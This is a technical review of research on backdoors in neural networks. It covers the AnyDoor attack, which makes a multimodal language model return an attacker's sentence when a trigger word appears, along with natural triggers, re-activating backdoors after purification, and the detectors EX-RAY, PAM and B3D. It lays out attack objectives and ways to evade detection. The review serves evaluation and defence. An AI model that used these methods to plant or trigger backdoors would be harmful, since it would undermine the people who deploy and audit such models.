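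Not every universal perturbation makes a good trigger. The original 2016 kind had an ASR of only 43.75%, and a variant that combined the pattern with warping had 0%. Han and colleagues think their pattern works because it shifts the starting noise about as much as a visible trigger does but has no distinct shape to reconstruct. Their comparison lacks a random pattern of equal strength, which would show whether the optimisation matters. It does seem to matter for image classifiers, since *Towards Backdoor Stealthiness in Model Parameter Space* found that random noise had a low ASR as a trigger even without a defence.

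For any planted perturbation, the evaluator should therefore test the finished trigger on both clean and poisoned models and report both success rates. *BackWeak* includes such a check, measuring the adversarial effect of its own triggers and those from earlier papers. If a trigger succeeds on 60% of inputs to a clean model and 82% of inputs to a poisoned one, poisoning has added 22 percentage points, and a defence that removes the backdoor perfectly may still leave ASR near 60%.

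### A text trigger without any poisoning

*Test-Time Backdoor Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* (Lu, Pang and colleagues, 2024) introduces AnyDoor, an attack on models that answer questions about pictures. The attacker adds one universal perturbation to every picture the model receives, for instance by putting a sticker on a robot's camera, and doesn't change the training data or the weights. The model then answers normally unless a question contains a trigger word ("SUDO" in most of the experiments), in which case it responds with a sentence the attacker chose.

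Let x be a picture, q a question, q* the same question with the trigger word, and r the attacker's sentence. The attacker looks for the perturbation v that minimises the average of

w₁·loss(r, f(x + v, q*)) + w₂·loss(f(x, q), f(x + v, q))

The first term is small when the model responds to the trigger word with the attacker's sentence. The second is small when, without that word, the model answers as it would for the unaltered picture. The weights w₁ and w₂ balance the two terms, and both are normally 1. The attacker doesn't need correct answers to the questions, but does need white-box access to the model to compute gradients.

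Lu and colleagues computed perturbations from as few as 40 pairs of pictures and questions and tested them on 200 others. With a noisy border six pixels wide, the model LLaVA-1.5 produced the exact sentence for 89.5% of triggered questions on one dataset, and for 95.0% and 95.5% on two others. Success depended heavily on the design of the perturbation. On the first dataset, patches in the four corners succeeded 3% of the time when they were 32 pixels wide and 87.5% of the time when they were 48 pixels wide.

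The default trigger and target text also favoured the attack. Average success was 65.1% over ten random pairs of trigger and target text, and 46.5% when the target was a command to delete an account. Adding random noise to the images cut success from 89.5% to 74.0% on the first dataset, and from 95.5% to 45.5% on a dataset of synthetic images.

Ordinary answers changed more than the description of the attack suggests. On BLIP-2, a model that gives short answers, only 60.5% of the answers to questions without the trigger matched the reference. An owner who compared answers before and after the sticker appeared might well notice the change. The trigger was also less exact than intended, since lower-case "sudo" worked 59.5% of the time even though the perturbation was computed for "SUDO".

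Lu and colleagues call this a backdoor because the attacker sets up the behaviour at one time and somebody activates it at another. That description is reasonable for the owner of a robot with a sticker on its camera, because the whole system behaves normally until someone says the trigger word. But "backdoor" usually means behaviour implanted in the model, and here the model is unchanged. If the owner removes the sticker, the word has no effect. "Universal perturbation with a text trigger" is therefore a more accurate name.

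The name affects which defences people expect to work. Filtering the training data or searching for implanted weights can't help, because nobody has tampered with the data or the weights. Once the owner blocks one perturbation, the attacker can compute another for a different word. Any defence has to inspect or alter the inputs, or make the model less sensitive to perturbations in general.

A real backdoor can also have triggers in more than one kind of input. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Skin*, start from a model with a backdoor in one modality, such as text, and find a trigger for it in a modality that nobody poisoned, such as images. The search exploits the internal representation that the two modalities share. Here the weights do contain a backdoor for a defence to remove.

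A control test on a clean model distinguishes the two situations. AnyDoor achieves its entire success rate on a clean model, so none of that success is evidence of a backdoor. The same caution applies to a universal perturbation that works on a purified model. For AnyDoor, the evaluator should also try the trigger word with unaltered pictures, which Lu and colleagues' main results don't cover. If the word has no effect on them, the behaviour depends on the perturbation.

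### Clean models that look backdoored

A model can respond to a small pattern because the real difference between two of its classes is small. Liu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *EX-RAY*, call such a pattern a natural trigger. In their example, a patch of 25 by 25 pixels resembling a junco's eyes and beak makes a clean ImageNet model classify 78% of hummingbird pictures as juncos.

Natural triggers caused many false alarms in the second round of TrojAI, where models classified synthetic traffic signs. Some classes were blue octagons that differed only in the symbol at the centre, so adding the right symbol changed the class. Up to 40% of the 552 clean models had natural triggers that were hard to distinguish from planted ones.

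A stricter limit on size doesn't solve the problem, because the planted triggers in that round ranged from 85 to 3,200 pixels. When the scanner ABS searched for triggers up to the largest size, it flagged more than 400 of the clean models.

These are false alarms if the defence is meant to detect tampering, but not if it is meant to detect vulnerability. The model's maker planted no backdoor, but *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* describes natural backdoors as just as dangerous as planted ones, since an attacker can use them without poisoning anything. Yingqi Liu and colleagues had argued a year earlier that the origin still matters because it determines the remedy. A user should reject or repair a model that somebody has tampered with, whereas similar classes will always be easy to confuse.

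In a small experiment on CIFAR-10, five models with planted triggers and five with natural ones were retrained to ignore the recovered patterns. The smallest pattern that still worked grew on average from 19 to 97 pixels for planted triggers, but only from 25.8 to 60.2 for natural ones.

### How EX-RAY compares features

EX-RAY starts with a pattern, found by a scanner such as ABS, that makes the model classify pictures from a victim class V as a target class T. It then checks whether the pattern uses the same internal features that normally distinguish V from T.

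The method splits the model at an inner layer. Let g(x) be the activations at that layer for a picture x, and let h be the rest of the model, which turns activations into a class. EX-RAY looks for the smallest mask M, with one number between 0 and 1 for each feature, that satisfies two conditions for pictures x_V and x_T:

h(M·g(x_T) + (1 − M)·g(x_V)) = T

h(M·g(x_V) + (1 − M)·g(x_T)) = V

Copying the masked features from a T picture into a V picture must change the V picture's class to T, and copying them from a V picture into a T picture must change the T picture's class to V. The second condition is included because a pattern can also work by suppressing V's features, which a search in one direction may miss.

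EX-RAY computes one mask, M₁, from clean pictures of V and T, and another, M₂, from V pictures with and without the pattern. It classifies the pattern as natural if the masks overlap enough:

sum(min(M₁, M₂)) > β · min(sum(M₁), sum(M₂))

For example, with five features, M₁ might be (1, 1, 0.5, 0, 0) and M₂ (1, 0.8, 0, 0, 0.2). The smaller numbers in each position add up to 1.8, which is 90% of the smaller mask's total of 2. If β is 0.8, EX-RAY would treat the pattern as natural. If M₂ were (0, 0.2, 0, 1, 0.8), the overlap would be only 0.2, or 10%, and EX-RAY would treat the pattern as planted.

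Two masks can have the same effect without overlapping much, so EX-RAY also swaps them and checks whether each still changes the class of more than 80% of images in the other comparison. EX-RAY classifies a model as clean if all its patterns are natural.

The table shows how many models ABS flagged, alone and with EX-RAY. The planted triggers are coloured polygons in the TrojAI rounds and patches on ImageNet.

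| Models | Backdoored, flagged by ABS | Backdoored, flagged with EX-RAY | Clean, flagged by ABS | Clean, flagged with EX-RAY |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TrojAI round 2 | 254 of 276 | 198 | 218 of 552 | 19 |
| TrojAI round 3 | 235 of 252 | 200 | 208 of 504 | 46 |
| TrojAI round 4 | 137 of 143 | 105 | 355 of 504 | 53 |
| ImageNet | 7 of 7 | 7 | 7 of 17 | 0 |

Across all of Yingqi Liu and colleagues' tests with ABS, including those on triggers that work like photo filters, EX-RAY removed between 78% and 100% of false alarms but lost up to 30% of true detections. With Neural Cleanse as the scanner, false alarms on the 552 clean models in round 2 fell from 332 to 73, and true detections fell from 180 to 127. The researchers had deliberately set ABS to search for large triggers, which produces many false alarms for EX-RAY to remove, so a more cautious scanner would leave less room for improvement.

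Whether the exchange is worthwhile depends on how common backdoors are. Suppose one in 100 downloaded models has a backdoor. At the round 2 rates, about 2% of ABS's alarms would be genuine, compared with 17% after EX-RAY. But with EX-RAY, the user would miss 28% of backdoored models instead of 8%.

EX-RAY can mistake a planted trigger for a natural one, which matters for planted universal perturbations. It made this mistake on a TrojAI model where the victim and target signs differed mainly in having red or white borders, and the planted trigger happened to be a red polygon. An attacker could cause the same confusion on purpose by planting a pattern made of the target class's own features, which is how Zhao and colleagues describe their video trigger. None of these papers tests EX-RAY on such a trigger, but this seems a likely way to evade it.

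Yingqi Liu and colleagues tested an attacker who trains the model so that triggered pictures produce activations like those of the target class. At the strongest useful setting, the attack success rate was 97%, and EX-RAY could catch the backdoored model only by also flagging 65% of 20 clean models. However, clean accuracy fell to 82%, from 89% at the weakest setting.

A test of any trigger-inversion defence therefore needs many clean models, including some whose classes are very similar to each other, and should report false alarms alongside detections. Similarly, for language models, *Inverting Trojans in LLMs* (2025) points out that a search for trigger words must exclude words naturally associated with the target response, which would otherwise look like triggers.

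Evaluators can train clean models for comparison, but ordinary users usually can't. *Inverting Trojans in LLMs* criticises detectors that need a clean model to set their thresholds, because a user who had one could use it instead of the suspect model. As a partial substitute, *Pick your Poison* proposes searching for a pattern that fools the suspect model but not a repaired one. This should filter out patterns that fool almost any model, provided that the repair has removed the backdoor.

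## Bringing a backdoor back after a defence

A purified model can ignore the original trigger and still respond to a slightly different one. Since 2024, three groups have tried to re-activate backdoors in purified models. Each reports high success rates and concludes that current defences leave much of the backdoor in place. Whether that conclusion holds depends on how often the same attacks succeed on clean models, which never had a backdoor.

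### Measuring what a defence leaves behind

In *Breaking the False Sense of Security in Backdoor Defense through Re-Activation Attack*, Zhu, Liang and Wu (2024) looked for remains of the backdoor in a model's internal activations. They compared a backdoored model, a purified model made from it, and a clean model, and summarised the comparison in a number called the backdoor existence coefficient (BEC), which they calculated in three steps.

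1. The evaluator finds the neurons that carry the backdoor. In the backdoored model, she measures how strongly each neuron reacts to the trigger, and keeps those that react most.
2. She runs triggered pictures through all three models and records the activations of the neurons in those positions. For each layer, she computes S, a standard measure of how similar two models' activations are. S is 1 if they are identical.
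3. She rescales S so that the backdoored model scores 1 and the clean model scores 0, then averages over the layers.

In the third step, the value for one layer is

[S(purified, backdoored) − S(clean, backdoored)] ÷ [1 − S(clean, backdoored)]

In a hypothetical example, S is 0.4 between the clean and backdoored models and 0.85 between the purified and backdoored ones. The layer's score is (0.85 − 0.4) ÷ (1 − 0.4) = 0.75, so by this measure the purified model is much closer to the backdoored model than to the clean one.

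Zhu and colleagues found that BEC stayed high in purified models even when ASR had fallen almost to zero. BEC was relatively low after I-BAU, SAU and FT-SAM, and the researchers suggest this is because these defences resemble adversarial training. It was especially high after FST, which resets the last layers of the network and so mostly cuts the connection between the backdoor's features and the output. For most attacks, defences that left a higher BEC were also easier to defeat with the white-box attack described below, although each correlation covers only six defences.

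BEC may also be high partly because the purified model starts from the backdoored model's weights. The defence usually changes these weights only moderately, so the two models should be similar even in neurons unrelated to the trigger. A separately trained clean model need not have the same features in the same positions. Computing BEC for randomly chosen neurons would have shown how much this similarity contributes to the score. BEC is also usable only by researchers, because it requires the trigger, the original backdoored model and a clean model.

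### Searching for a trigger that still works

A more direct test is to look for an input that re-activates the backdoor. In Zhu and colleagues' attack, the attacker knows the original trigger ξ but can't change the purified model. He looks for a small change Δ to the trigger, the same for every picture, so that the new trigger is

ξ′ = ξ + Δ,  with ‖Δ‖ ≤ ρ

The search resembles the one for a universal perturbation, except that the pictures already carry the trigger. Writing p(t) for the probability of the target class, the attacker minimises the sum over his triggered pictures of

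−log p(t) − λ·log(1 − highest probability of any other class)

The first term is small when the model favours the target class. The second grows when the model is confident in some other class. Zhu and colleagues set λ to 1 and ran the search with three kinds of access:

- With white-box access to the purified model, the attacker follows gradients.
- With queries that return class probabilities, he searches at random. He changes a square block of Δ, tests the result on his triggered pictures, and keeps the change if the loss falls.
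- With very few queries, he runs several defences himself, finds a Δ that works on the resulting surrogate models, and uses it on the real one.

In the first two cases, the attacker had 1,000 triggered pictures and could change each pixel value by at most 0.05 on a scale of 0 to 1, or about 13 on a scale of 0 to 255. The query search tests each candidate on the whole set and could use up to 10,000 queries per picture, or 10 million in total, which a monitored service would probably notice. A real attacker might need far fewer, because in a test on Blended the query search worked with small sets of pictures and didn't improve much with larger ones.

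The main experiment tested seven attacks and six defences on CIFAR-10, with 10% of the training data poisoned. The table gives the mean attack success rate (ASR) over the seven attacks, in percent. Before any defence, it was 98.3%.

| Defence | Original trigger | Changed trigger, query search | Changed trigger, white-box search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | 57.2 | 71.6 | 97.6 |
| NAD | 29.0 | 54.0 | 97.2 |
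| I-BAU | 6.8 | 60.3 | 84.8 |
| FT-SAM | 4.3 | 75.1 | 96.0 |
| SAU | 2.1 | 43.2 | 91.5 |
| FST | 2.4 | 55.3 | 96.5 |
| Mean | 17.0 | 59.9 | 93.9 |

The 17% mean hides how much the defences varied. Neural Cleanse left ASR exactly unchanged, at 97% or more, for four of the seven attacks, presumably because it didn't flag those models. Excluding these cases, where there was nothing to re-activate, mean ASR is about 8% with the original trigger, 56% with the query search and 93% with the white-box search.

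The query search also did worse than the original trigger in six of the 42 combinations of attack and defence. After NAD, the original Blended trigger had an ASR of 47.6%, while the changed one had 14.1%. For LF, an attack with a smooth, low-frequency trigger, the rates were 75.5% and 17.0%. The search starts from an initial perturbation rather than the original trigger, and accepts only steps that lower the loss, so in these cases it probably started at a worse point and never matched the original trigger. An attacker could test both triggers and use whichever worked better, which would raise the mean from 60% to 63%.

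For the transfer attack, Zhu and colleagues divided the defences into two groups of three and used each group as surrogates for the other. The attacker had five times as many triggered pictures, and the limit applied to the overall size of Δ instead of to each pixel. Mean ASR was about 99% against Neural Cleanse and NAD, 85% against I-BAU, 81% against SAU and 70% against FST. The preprint has no usable transfer result for FT-SAM because that column is identical to the I-BAU column in its white-box table.

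Zhu and colleagues also attacked CLIP, a model that matches pictures with captions. After CleanCLIP, a fine-tuning defence made for such models, the original trigger had a mean ASR of 26.8% over four attacks. A white-box search raised this to 80.5%, and a transfer attack raised it to 70.2%. The transfer attack's only surrogate was a model repaired by another kind of fine-tuning, and they suggest this may explain why the perturbation transferred so well.

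### The same search on clean models

Zhu and colleagues also ran the white-box and query searches on clean models. The table compares the resulting ASRs (%) with the averages for purified models.

| Dataset and network | Query search: clean | Query search: purified | White-box search: clean | White-box search: purified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 57.0 | 59.9 | 85.0 | 93.9 |
| CIFAR-10, VGG-19 | 43.6 | 51.0 | 68.8 | 85.2 |
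| German traffic signs, ResNet-18 | 50.9 | 61.8 | 53.3 | 67.1 |
| Tiny ImageNet, ResNet-18 | 14.0 | 40.8 | 39.8 | 71.0 |

In the first row, which corresponds to the main experiment, the query search did almost as well on clean models (57% ASR) as on purified ones (60%). If we leave out the four models that Neural Cleanse hadn't changed, the purified average falls to 56% and the gap disappears. The search also added less on purified models, where it raised ASR by 43 points, from 17% to 60%. On clean models it added almost 57 points, since the original trigger should succeed close to 0% of the time. On average, then, the CIFAR-10 query results are no evidence that the attack used a surviving backdoor.

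The white-box gap on the same models is larger, at nine points, but both rates are close to 100%, which makes differences hard to see. A smaller limit on Δ would have allowed a better comparison. Zhu and colleagues did vary the limit on purified models, where small perturbations did not easily reach high success rates and large ones approached 100%. Repeating this on clean models would show whether attacking a purified model takes a smaller perturbation than attacking a clean one.

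The evidence for re-activation is much stronger on Tiny ImageNet, where the gaps are 27 points for queries and 31 for white-box access. With 200 classes, it is harder to find one pattern that sends most pictures to a single class, so the attack succeeds less often on clean models, which leaves room for a larger gap. However, the average for purified models covers every defence, so part of the gap could come from models whose defence had failed against the original trigger, as Neural Cleanse did on CIFAR-10.

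In the slides for their conference talk, Zhu and colleagues also compare the original trigger, the changed trigger and an ordinary universal perturbation computed without the trigger. The two triggers work through very similar internal mechanisms, while the perturbation works differently. Starting the search from the original trigger makes it easier and faster, and both triggers withstand random noise better than the perturbation does. The faster search and the resistance to noise suggest that the original trigger contributes to the attack. The similarity of mechanism is weaker evidence, because the changed trigger is the whole original trigger plus a small perturbation, and two nearly identical patterns should affect a model in similar ways.

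If the attack succeeds mostly because of the model's ordinary vulnerability to adversarial perturbations, purifying the model more thoroughly will not help much, and the owner needs a defence against such perturbations in general.

### Adding noise to every input

One such defence adds random noise to every query, which disrupts the search because the attacker can no longer tell whether a small change to Δ has helped. Zhu and colleagues tested this on four purified CIFAR-10 models, apparently using the Blended attack. Without noise, the query search had an ASR between 73% and 87%.

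| Noise level | Clean accuracy (%) | ASR (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 88.9–92.1 | 72.0–90.9 |
| 0.03 | 81.3–84.8 | 67.4–86.4 |
| 0.05 | 67.2–70.1 | 56.7–74.6 |

They write that larger noise levels stop the attack but significantly reduce accuracy. The figures support only the claim about accuracy. At the highest level, the models lost more than 20 points of clean accuracy, and the attack still succeeded more than half the time. At a noise level of 0.02, ASR against SAU was 84%, higher than without noise. The search is random, so some of this variation is probably chance, but nothing in the results suggests that a defender could stop this attack with an amount of noise that users would tolerate.

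### Retuning with a handful of poisoned pictures

Min, Qin and colleagues (2024), in *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense*, used a test with a much clearer control. In this test, which they call the retuning attack, they fine-tuned each purified model on a few triggered pictures with the attacker's label and watched how quickly the backdoor returned. A model that has completely lost its backdoor should need as many examples as a clean model to learn it.

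On CIFAR-10, the retuning set had 1,000 pictures, of which one was poisoned for Blended, two for LC (a clean-label attack), five for BadNets, and ten for SSBA, whose trigger varies with the picture. Retuning lasted five passes through the set.

They compared purified models with two controls. The first was a clean model retuned in the same way. The second was a backdoored model after exact purification, in which a defender who knows the real trigger fine-tunes the model on triggered pictures with their correct labels. No real defender knows the trigger, but this control starts from the same backdoored weights as the other purified models, so if it resists retuning, those weights can't fully explain why the others don't.

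The table shows mean ASR (%) over the four attacks for ResNet-18 models with 5% of the training data poisoned. ANP is a pruning defence, and BTI (also called BTI-DBF) is the inversion method that reconstructs triggers through features. The last row shows a defence that Min and colleagues propose.

| Model | ASR before retuning | ASR after retuning |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.7 | 2.7 |
| Exact purification | 1.3 | 2.2 |
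| ANP | 1.5 | 83.9 |
| I-BAU | 2.9 | 98.3 |
| FT-SAM | 3.0 | 87.3 |
| FST | 0.7 | 93.9 |
| BTI | 1.5 | 92.1 |
| Path-Aware Minimization | 2.2 | 4.6 |

FST looked as safe as a clean model before retuning, but afterwards the two were more than 90 points apart. The purified models must have kept something from the earlier training that made the backdoor easier to relearn. Ordinary adversarial weakness can't explain the gap, because the test uses the original trigger without perturbation.

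The size of the contrast depends on how many poisoned pictures the evaluator uses. Min and colleagues kept the number low because more would implant the backdoor in a clean model too. With BadNets on CIFAR-10, ten would have raised the clean model's ASR significantly. The test therefore measures how quickly a model relearns the backdoor, within a narrow range of settings. The backdoor also didn't return equally fast in every experiment. On the larger ResNet-50, retuning raised the ASR of BadNets to only 17.9% after I-BAU. With 1% poisoning, the ASR of Blended reached only 0.8% after ANP.

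Exact purification differs slightly from removing a backdoor because it trains the model to give the correct answer when the trigger is present. Retuning has to undo that training first, which may be why the exactly purified models relearned slightly less than the clean ones.

An attacker who can only submit inputs can't fine-tune the model. The threat is more realistic when the owner of a purified model fine-tunes it on new data for a particular task. If an attacker has slipped a few images containing the trigger into that data, the owner may unknowingly restore the backdoor.

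### A query-based attack that needs more than queries

Min and colleagues then tried to get the effect of retuning without changing the deployed model. Their hybrid attack, the query-based reactivation attack (QRA), uses a small neural network φ, the generator, to compute a perturbation for each triggered picture. This perturbation should make the purified model respond as the retuned model would.

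The attacker trains the generator on 500 clean and 500 triggered pictures by minimising the average of

D(retuned(x), purified(x + ε·φ(x))) + α·loss(exact(x + ε·φ(x)), y)

D measures the difference between two models' outputs, "exact" is the exactly purified model, and y is the picture's label. The perturbation can change each pixel value by at most 16 out of 255. With the first term alone, the attack also worked on clean models, so Min and colleagues added the second term, which penalises perturbations that make the exactly purified model give the wrong answer.

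The attack's name is misleading, because an attacker can't train this generator with queries alone. He needs the purified model's weights to make the retuned copy. He also needs an exactly purified model, which he can make only from the backdoored weights. Training the generator by gradient descent requires gradients that pass through the purified model, not just its outputs. Once the generator is trained, he only needs to be able to submit inputs.

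An attacker who trained the original model has its backdoored weights and could build stand-ins for the other models the attack needs by applying defences to his own copy. The relevant result for him is the mean ASR of 32.1% when the attack was transferred to a defence the attacker hadn't guessed. When the generator was trained on the purified model it attacked, ASR rose by 66 points on average across five defences.

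The controls are better than those for the universal search. On purified models, the perturbation had little effect on pictures without the trigger, and on clean models it had little effect with or without the trigger. The attack therefore needs both the trigger and a model that used to have the backdoor. These results are partly due to training, because the generator learns to make perturbations that have little effect on clean pictures and don't fool the exactly purified model. Two clean models trained separately have somewhat different weaknesses, so a generator might learn to fool one but not the other. Training a generator to do that would show how much of QRA's selectivity comes from the backdoor.

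### Path-Aware Minimization

To find out why exact purification resists retuning, Min and colleagues mixed the weights of the backdoored model, W₀, with those of each purified model, W₁:

W(t) = (1 − t)·W₀ + t·W₁

The interpolated model is the backdoored model at t = 0 and the purified one at t = 1. For the ordinary defences, ASR tended to rise above 20% once the backdoored model's share of the mix passed half. For exact purification, ASR stayed at 2% or less until that share passed 80%. Min and colleagues conclude that ordinary defences stop too early, when ASR is low but the backdoored model is still close along this path.

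Their defence, Path-Aware Minimization (PAM), pushes the model further away. The defender first uses BTI to reconstruct triggered pictures and gives them their correct labels. At each training step she moves temporarily from the current weights W a short distance ρ towards the backdoored weights:

W′ = W + ρ·(W₀ − W) ÷ ‖W₀ − W‖

The defender computes the gradient of the loss at W′ on the reconstructed and clean images together, then uses it to update W. The backdoor is stronger at W′ than at W, so this gradient still corrects for it after the gradient at W has become too small to help.

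On CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18 and 5% poisoning, PAM's mean clean accuracy was 92.7%, compared with 94.6% for the backdoored models. Replacing the path step with FT-SAM's method while keeping BTI's pictures didn't work, with ASR between 92% and 100% after retuning. PAM's result therefore seems to depend on the step towards the backdoored model, not only on better training data. PAM was weaker in a few other settings. After retuning, SSBA's ASR was 14.2% with ResNet-50 and 14.3% on Tiny ImageNet.

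A larger ρ gives more protection but reduces accuracy somewhat. For Blended on CIFAR-10, increasing ρ from 0.1 to 0.5 cut ASR after retuning from 33.3% to 2.7%, while accuracy before retuning fell from 94.0% to 93.3%. Min and colleagues used 0.5 for Blended and SSBA but 0.9 for BadNets and LC. A defender doesn't know which attack she faces, so she can't choose ρ to suit the attack. Min and colleagues suggest taking a value that keeps clean accuracy, which she can measure, above a threshold such as 92%.

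These results are for retuning and don't show how PAM would do against an attacker who only changes his inputs. QRA can't test this if retuning fails, because its generator has to imitate a successfully retuned model. Min and colleagues left defences of this kind out of some of their QRA tests. The search used by Zhu and colleagues doesn't need a retuned model, so it would be a more informative test.

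### The argument that alternative triggers must exist

The attacks so far all build on the original trigger. In *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor*, Abad, Franch and colleagues (2026) instead start from a clean picture and look for an alternative trigger, a different pattern that activates the same backdoor. According to their abstract, they prove that such triggers exist and are an inevitable result of training a backdoor.

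The argument uses the activations just before the model's last layer. Let d be the average direction in which the original trigger moves these activations. Moving along d raises the target class's score much more than the other classes' scores, so any change to a picture that moves its activations along d should favour the target class. The network also compresses each picture, from 3,072 pixel values to 512 activations on CIFAR-10, so many changes besides the original trigger should produce much the same movement.

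This is a plausible account of how alternative triggers could work, but it isn't a proof, and the body of the paper presents it as an interpretation. Compression means that many inputs share the same activations, but it doesn't guarantee that every clean picture has one of those inputs within a small distance. The argument also isn't specific to backdoors, since a clean classifier too has directions that raise the score of each class, and adversarial perturbations exploit them.

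A related problem is that Abad and colleagues define the "backdoor region" in two ways, first as part of the set of activations that the last layer assigns to the target class, and later as the whole set. Under the second definition, the region includes ordinary photographs of the target class and every successful adversarial example aimed at that class. Any model that adversarial examples can fool would then have an alternative trigger.

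One experiment tested the direction d by moving the activations of 100 clean CIFAR-10 pictures along it in a model with a BadNets backdoor. The average probability of the target class was about 7% at the start, about 90% after 60% of the distance that the real trigger covers, and nearly 100% at the full distance. The direction clearly controls the output. Running the same test in a clean model, using the direction from one class's average activations to another's, would show whether a backdoor direction is unusual in this respect.

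### Whether alternative triggers use the backdoor

To find the patterns, Abad and colleagues built a feature-guided attack (FGA). For each picture x, it maximises

−loss(t, f(x)) + β·(activations of x · d)

The first term favours the target class t, and the second favours activations that point along d. The attack takes 200 small steps using the model's gradients, and in the main tests it could change each pixel value by up to 32 out of 255. It requires white-box access and the original trigger, which it uses to estimate d. Because it computes a new pattern for each picture, most researchers would call the result an adversarial perturbation. Abad and colleagues leave to future work the search for one alternative trigger that works on many pictures.

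They then applied it to CIFAR-10 models purified by two defences, NAD and BAN. BAN fine-tunes a model while adding adversarial noise to its neurons. The table gives ASR as percentages.

| Backdoor | Original trigger after BAN | FGA after BAN | Original trigger after NAD | FGA after NAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 11.7 | 80.9 | 8.9 | 63.4 |
| WaNet | 8.6 | 82.0 | 10.4 | 68.1 |
| Blended | 9.4 | 87.5 | 7.9 | 79.1 |
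| Input-aware | 21.1 | 74.2 | 10.4 | 85.0 |

Most of the attack success rates (ASRs) for the original trigger are about the same as those of a model without a backdoor. Clean models in the same study had ASRs of roughly 10% on CIFAR-10, 1% on CIFAR-100 and 0.5% on Tiny ImageNet, probably because the test images included the target class.

The paper's introduction states that alternative triggers still have an ASR above 90% after defences have reduced the original trigger to random guessing. None of the eight results for BAN and NAD reaches 90%. The rates above 90% come from tests of unlearning, in which the defender fine-tunes the model on triggered pictures with correct labels. When the defender used FGA's own patterns as triggers, a new run of FGA still had an ASR of 95% to 99% for three of the four backdoors on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, even when it could change pixel values by at most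 8 out of 255. But this unlearning had also failed to stop the patterns used in the fine-tuning, which still worked more than 95% of the time.

In the other version, the defender unlearns the original trigger. That trigger's ASR fell close to random guessing, except for input-aware triggers, but alternative triggers often remained highly effective, particularly with larger perturbations. This version matches the paper's claim better, since the defence worked as intended and the attack still succeeded.

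Abad and colleagues did not run FGA on a clean model as a control. They tested clean models only with the original triggers, which had no effect, as expected, because those models had never learned them. This result doesn't show how clean models would respond to FGA, which computes a perturbation for each picture. Zhu and colleagues reached 85% on clean CIFAR-10 models with one perturbation for all pictures and a pixel limit of about 13 out of 255. FGA, with a limit of 32, could easily do as well or better.

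Abad and colleagues' own baseline adds to the doubt. It is an ordinary targeted attack, which follows gradients towards the target class without using d. With the same limit of 32, it did at least as well as FGA for all 12 combinations of dataset and backdoor on ResNet-18. For BadNets on Tiny ImageNet, for example, its ASR was 93.2%, against 89.5% for FGA. They take this as a sign that both methods find the backdoor region, and report that both move the activations in similar directions, with FGA closer to d. But d also points towards the target class, so any successful attack on that class might move along it to some extent.

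Attack success also didn't track the strength of the backdoor. On CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, WaNet had the weakest backdoor, with an original ASR of 60.3%, yet FGA succeeded on 100% of pictures. The input-aware backdoor was stronger, at 88.3%, but the ordinary targeted attack with a limit of 8 succeeded only 22.3% of the time, compared with 97% to 99% for the other three backdoors. One possible reason is that input-aware training trains the classifier to ignore patterns made for other pictures, which may also make it less sensitive to perturbations. If FGA worked mainly through the backdoor, one would expect its success rate to match the original ASR more closely.

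Another baseline result suggests the opposite but is also inconclusive. When the researchers perturbed images to cause any error, the models rarely chose the backdoor's target class (only 1.03% of the time for WaNet on CIFAR-10), so backdoor training had not made that class the easiest mistake. Abad and colleagues reasonably warn that a defender can't take this as a sign that a model is clean. But it does mean that FGA succeeds because it aims at the target class, and aiming at any other class may also work. Running FGA towards each of the other nine classes, with a direction estimated for each, would test this without a clean model. If the backdoor's class needed much smaller perturbations than the rest, the attack would probably be using what remained of the backdoor after the defence.

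## Defences that can only query the model

The researchers who re-activated backdoors knew the original trigger, and most could also read the purified model's weights. A customer of an online prediction service knows neither the trigger nor the weights. She can only send inputs and use the returned scores or labels to decide whether the model has a backdoor, or whether a particular input carries a trigger.

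These two decisions call for different methods. A defender can inspect a classifier once, before relying on it, and use millions of queries. Screening happens for every input while the user waits, so it can use only a few dozen queries per input. In both cases, the method depends on whether the service returns scores or only labels, and on what else the defender has, such as clean images or other models for comparison.

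### Searching for a trigger with scores

*Black-box Detection of Backdoor Attacks with Limited Information and Data* (Dong, Yang and colleagues, 2021) adapts Neural Cleanse to services that return class probabilities. Its method, B3D, runs the same search but estimates the gradients by trial and error because it has no access to the weights.

For every pixel, B3D keeps a probability q that the mask covers it. At each step, it draws 50 random masks using these probabilities, applies each one to a batch of clean pictures, and calculates the loss from the returned scores. It then raises q for pixels that tended to be in the masks with low losses. To do this, B3D writes q as ½(tanh θ + 1), so that θ can be any number, and estimates the gradient with respect to θ as

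(1/k) · Σⱼ F(mⱼ) · 2(mⱼ − q)

Here k is the number of masks, mⱼ is 1 if mask j covers the pixel and 0 if it doesn't, and F(mⱼ) is the loss for that mask. Suppose q is 0.5 and the search draws only two masks. One covers the pixel and has a loss of 1, while the other doesn't and has a loss of 3. The estimate is (1 − 3) ÷ 2 = −1. A negative gradient means raising θ lowers the loss, so the pixel becomes more likely to be in the mask. The search uses another 50 random variations to adjust the pattern's colours in a similar way.

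B3D flags a class if its mask is an outlier by Neural Cleanse's rule. That rule can work badly when there are few classes, so B3D also flags any class whose mask is smaller than a quarter of the median mask size.

The search is expensive. Each step tests 100 candidates on a batch of pictures, for every class:

queries = classes × steps × 100 × pictures per batch

In a made-up example with ten classes, 1,000 steps and batches of 32 pictures, this comes to 32 million queries. Dong and colleagues ran each search until it converged and don't report the total number of queries.

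B3D correctly identified whether a model was clean or backdoored for 97.5% of 200 CIFAR-10 models, 100% of 172 traffic-sign models and 96% of 200 models trained on ten ImageNet classes. Neural Cleanse, which had full access to the weights, scored 95%, 100% and 96%. The triggers were small squares, at most 3 pixels wide on CIFAR-10 and the traffic signs and 15 pixels wide on ImageNet.

B3D used between 500 and 12,630 clean pictures per dataset. A variant that replaces them with synthetic pictures did about as well, at 97.5%, 100% and 95.5%. The synthetic pictures have to be spread evenly over the model's classes, because if the model already assigned most of them to one class, the search would find a tiny "trigger" for that class whether or not it had a backdoor. On the two smaller datasets, the defender can start from random noise and use queries to adjust it until each class has 100 pictures.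 On ImageNet, starting from noise didn't help, and Dong and colleagues needed an image generator.

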